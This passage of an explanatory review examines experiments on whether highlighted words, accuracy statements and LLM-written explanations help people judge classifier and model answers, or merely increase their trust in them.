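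Highlighting ten words without showing the classifier's label improved people's accuracy only slightly. Showing the label raised their accuracy by about 21% compared with no help, and adding a statement that the classifier was 87% accurate brought the improvement to about 46%. Showing the label with highlighted words had a similar effect to showing it with the accuracy statement. Even random highlights made people trust the label more.

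The effect of random highlights suggests that part of the benefit came from persuasion. Suppose a person follows the classifier on a share f of the reviews, chosen without any judgement, and gives the opposite answer on the rest:

accuracy = 0.87 × f + 0.13 × (1 − f)

Accuracy is 61% if f is 0.65 and 72% if f is 0.80. If unaided accuracy is 50%, the relative gains are close to the improvements of 21% and 46%, so greater trust could produce gains of this size without better understanding. If the classifier were right only half the time, accuracy would stay at 50% whatever the value of f. Lai and Tan found that people trusted correct predictions more than incorrect ones, so they used some judgement. But they also trusted the classifier more when they read a statement of its accuracy, even if the statement suggested that it performed poorly.

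#### Speed and the quality of the highlight

Highlights can also help by saving time. Ramírez, Baez and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Impact of Text Highlighting in Crowdsourcing Tasks*, asked 1,337 crowd workers simple questions about texts, such as whether a product review was about a book. The highlights were text that other workers had marked as reasons for an answer, not explanations of a classifier's decision, and two researchers had rated their quality.

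Useful highlights did not significantly improve accuracy over plain text, but they reduced the median time for a product review from 15.6 to 9.5 seconds. In a more demanding version, workers saw six abstracts per page and decided whether each study involved technology for online social interaction. Highlights reduced the median time by 44%, from 23.4 to 13.1 seconds, with no loss of accuracy. The two groups may have differed, though, because 41% of the workers who were offered the highlighted version took the task, compared with 23% of those offered the plain version.

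Poor highlights could lower accuracy, and the effect depended on what was wrong with them. The table shows F1 scores on the same question about abstracts for groups in which a third, two-thirds or none of the abstracts had useful highlights. The score without any highlights was 0.72.

| Kind of highlight | None useful | A third useful | Two-thirds useful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading | 0.33 | 0.18 | 0.55 |
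| Uninformative | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| Good | – | 0.73 | 0.73 |

Uninformative highlights reduced accuracy only slightly, but misleading ones reduced it substantially. Part of that larger drop may be due to the texts, since confusing abstracts are more likely to receive misleading highlights. The comparison still suggests checking for highlighted words that point to the wrong answer before checking for those that add nothing.

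Speed can also be a misleading measure of whether highlights help. On the question about technology, the median time was 32.5 seconds without highlights and 18.5 seconds when none of the highlights was useful. Ramírez and colleagues suggest that workers learned to ignore the highlights.

Schuff and colleagues cite a recent meta-analysis by Haag of explanations in decision-support systems, which found no significant difference between types of explanation in their effect on performance.

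### Noticing errors

If highlights make people more willing to accept a classifier's answers, people's average accuracy can rise even as they get worse at catching its mistakes. In this invented example, a classifier labels 100 reviews and gets 80 right, and people then accept or reject each label.

| Invented results | Without highlights | With highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Right labels accepted | 60 of 80 (75%) | 72 of 80 (90%) |
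| Wrong labels rejected | 12 of 20 (60%) | 5 of 20 (25%) |
| Correct judgements overall | 72 of 100 (72%) | 77 of 100 (77%) |

The highlights seem to help, since overall accuracy rises by five points. But people now accept 15 wrong labels instead of eight. The average hides this because it gives four times as much weight to the right labels:

overall accuracy = 0.8 × (share of right labels accepted) + 0.2 × (share of wrong labels rejected)

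If half the labels were wrong, the same behaviour would give an accuracy of 67.5% without highlights and 57.5% with them. If accepting a wrong label does five times as much harm as rejecting a right one, the total harm rises from 20 + (8 × 5) = 60 without highlights to 8 + (15 × 5) = 83 with them.

Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni obtained a real result with a similar pattern. In another of their tasks, participants guessed the true class of texts about which the network was less than 70% confident. They saw the network's answer and its probabilities, with up to three fragments for that answer and three against it, but not the text itself. The scoring again ran from −1 to 1. On scientific abstracts, the best method was layer-wise relevance propagation applied to short phrases:

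| Fragments shown | All abstracts | Network right | Network wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random phrases | 0.02 | 0.29 | −0.25 |
| Phrases chosen by relevance propagation | 0.17 | 0.60 | −0.26 |

The entire improvement came from abstracts that the network labelled correctly. When the network was wrong, the chosen phrases were no more useful than random ones.

#### False trust in written explanations

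*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) studied this problem with the language model DeepSeek R1. The explanations were written text, so the results apply only indirectly to highlights. The participants were high-school graduates, 25 in each of five groups. Each judged eight of the model's answers to difficult mathematics, physics and chemistry problems that most participants couldn't solve. Half the answers were wrong, and participants earned a bonus for every correct judgement.

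| Shown with the problem | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60% | 54% |
| Answer and an argument for it | 74% | 58% |
| Answer and the model's full reasoning text | 75% | 54% |
| Answer and a summary of that reasoning | 66% | 51% |
| Answer and arguments for and against it | 68% | 47% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that one-sided arguments and reasoning texts persuade people without informing them. Their figures support this better for the one-sided arguments, which increased acceptance of both right and wrong answers. The full reasoning raised acceptance of right answers by about 15 points and barely changed acceptance of wrong ones. False trust, which they measured as the share of accepted answers that were wrong, was highest when people saw no explanation, at 47.3%.

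Arguments for and against the answer gave the most promising result, because people accepted more right answers and fewer wrong ones than with the answer alone. But each percentage for wrong answers is based on only about 100 judgements, so even the gap between 58% and 47% is less than twice its standard error.

Palod and colleagues also warn against mistaking distrust for good judgement. When participants found the full reasoning unhelpful, they accepted only 36% of the answers and judged 67% correctly. When they found it helpful, they judged 56% correctly. Most of the answers that came with unhelpful reasoning happened to be wrong, so distrust was usually the right response whether or not people had found a mistake. The higher accuracy therefore doesn't show that poor explanations made people more discerning. Because someone who rejects every answer will catch every error, a study needs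 to report how many right answers people accept as well as how many wrong ones they reject.

The closest equivalent for highlights would be to mark words for and against the label in different colours. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni had already shown people fragments of both kinds, with poor results when the network was wrong, but those people couldn't read the full text. A new test should show the full text with both kinds of words marked.

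### Feeling helped and being helped

Researchers who measure performance often collect ratings too, so they can compare how useful people find an explanation with how much it helps them. In Hase and Bansal's study, people's ratings of explanation quality did not predict how well they guessed the classifier's outputs for edited texts.

Palod and colleagues asked participants whether each explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. Participants said the one-sided argument had helped 83% of the time, although a different model wrote it after the first model had answered. They said the same of the full reasoning only 57% of the time, although the first model had at least produced it before answering. The figure for the arguments for and against was 72%, even though these seemed to do the most to help people tell right answers from wrong ones.

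Schuff and colleagues developed a questionnaire to measure how predictable a system feels, with statements such as "The system behaves in a predictable manner." People who saw the scores as coloured words found the classifier more predictable than people who saw the same scores as bar charts, but they were no better at predicting it. The correlation between felt predictability and correct predictions was only 0.05.

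Some groups used a version of the classifier with random noise added to its word scores. The noise made people's predictions less accurate but did not make the system feel less predictable. Schuff and colleagues suspect that people relied on their own sense of whether a sentence was positive and mistook this for knowledge of the classifier. However, in a more flexible analysis that also accounted for trust, how predictable the system felt was modestly linked to correct predictions, and people who trusted the system more predicted it less well.

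Explanations that people rate as more helpful do sometimes improve performance. *Effective Explanations Support Planning Under Uncertainty* (Zhou, Besch and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which people wrote directions for finding treasure on 24 maps. A computer model sorted the directions into good, medium and bad by simulating a traveller who followed them. Fifty people then rated how helpful the directions were, while 150 others used them to navigate with only a small area of the map visible. Each step up in quality raised the helpfulness ratings by about 18 points and shortened the average route by 3.65 moves.

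The ratings most likely agreed with the routes because the raters could see the map. They could trace a set of directions from the start to the treasure and notice where a traveller would get lost. Someone rating a highlight has no comparable view of the classifier, so they can judge only whether the words seem reasonable. The directions also differed widely in quality by design, which made them easier to rank. The study compared ratings by one group with routes taken by another, so it doesn't show that individual navigators knew how much the directions had helped them.

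A rating study could include a similar check. After seeing a few highlights, readers could predict the classifier's output for new texts and see the actual outputs before rating how useful the highlights were.

The test should also include questions that the highlight can't answer. For *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) interviewed nine people about explanations of decisions on credit limits. The participants generally understood what an explanation showed, but they often made assumptions when they wanted information it didn't contain. In a further study with 316 people, software that pointed out the limits of an explanation and offered a suitable additional one made people better at recognising unsupported conclusions.

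A reader could make the same mistake with a highlight on "superb" by assuming that the classifier would label the review negative without that word. Researchers can check for this in a forward-prediction test by asking readers what the classifier would do if "superb" were missing, and including "the highlight doesn't show this" among the answers.
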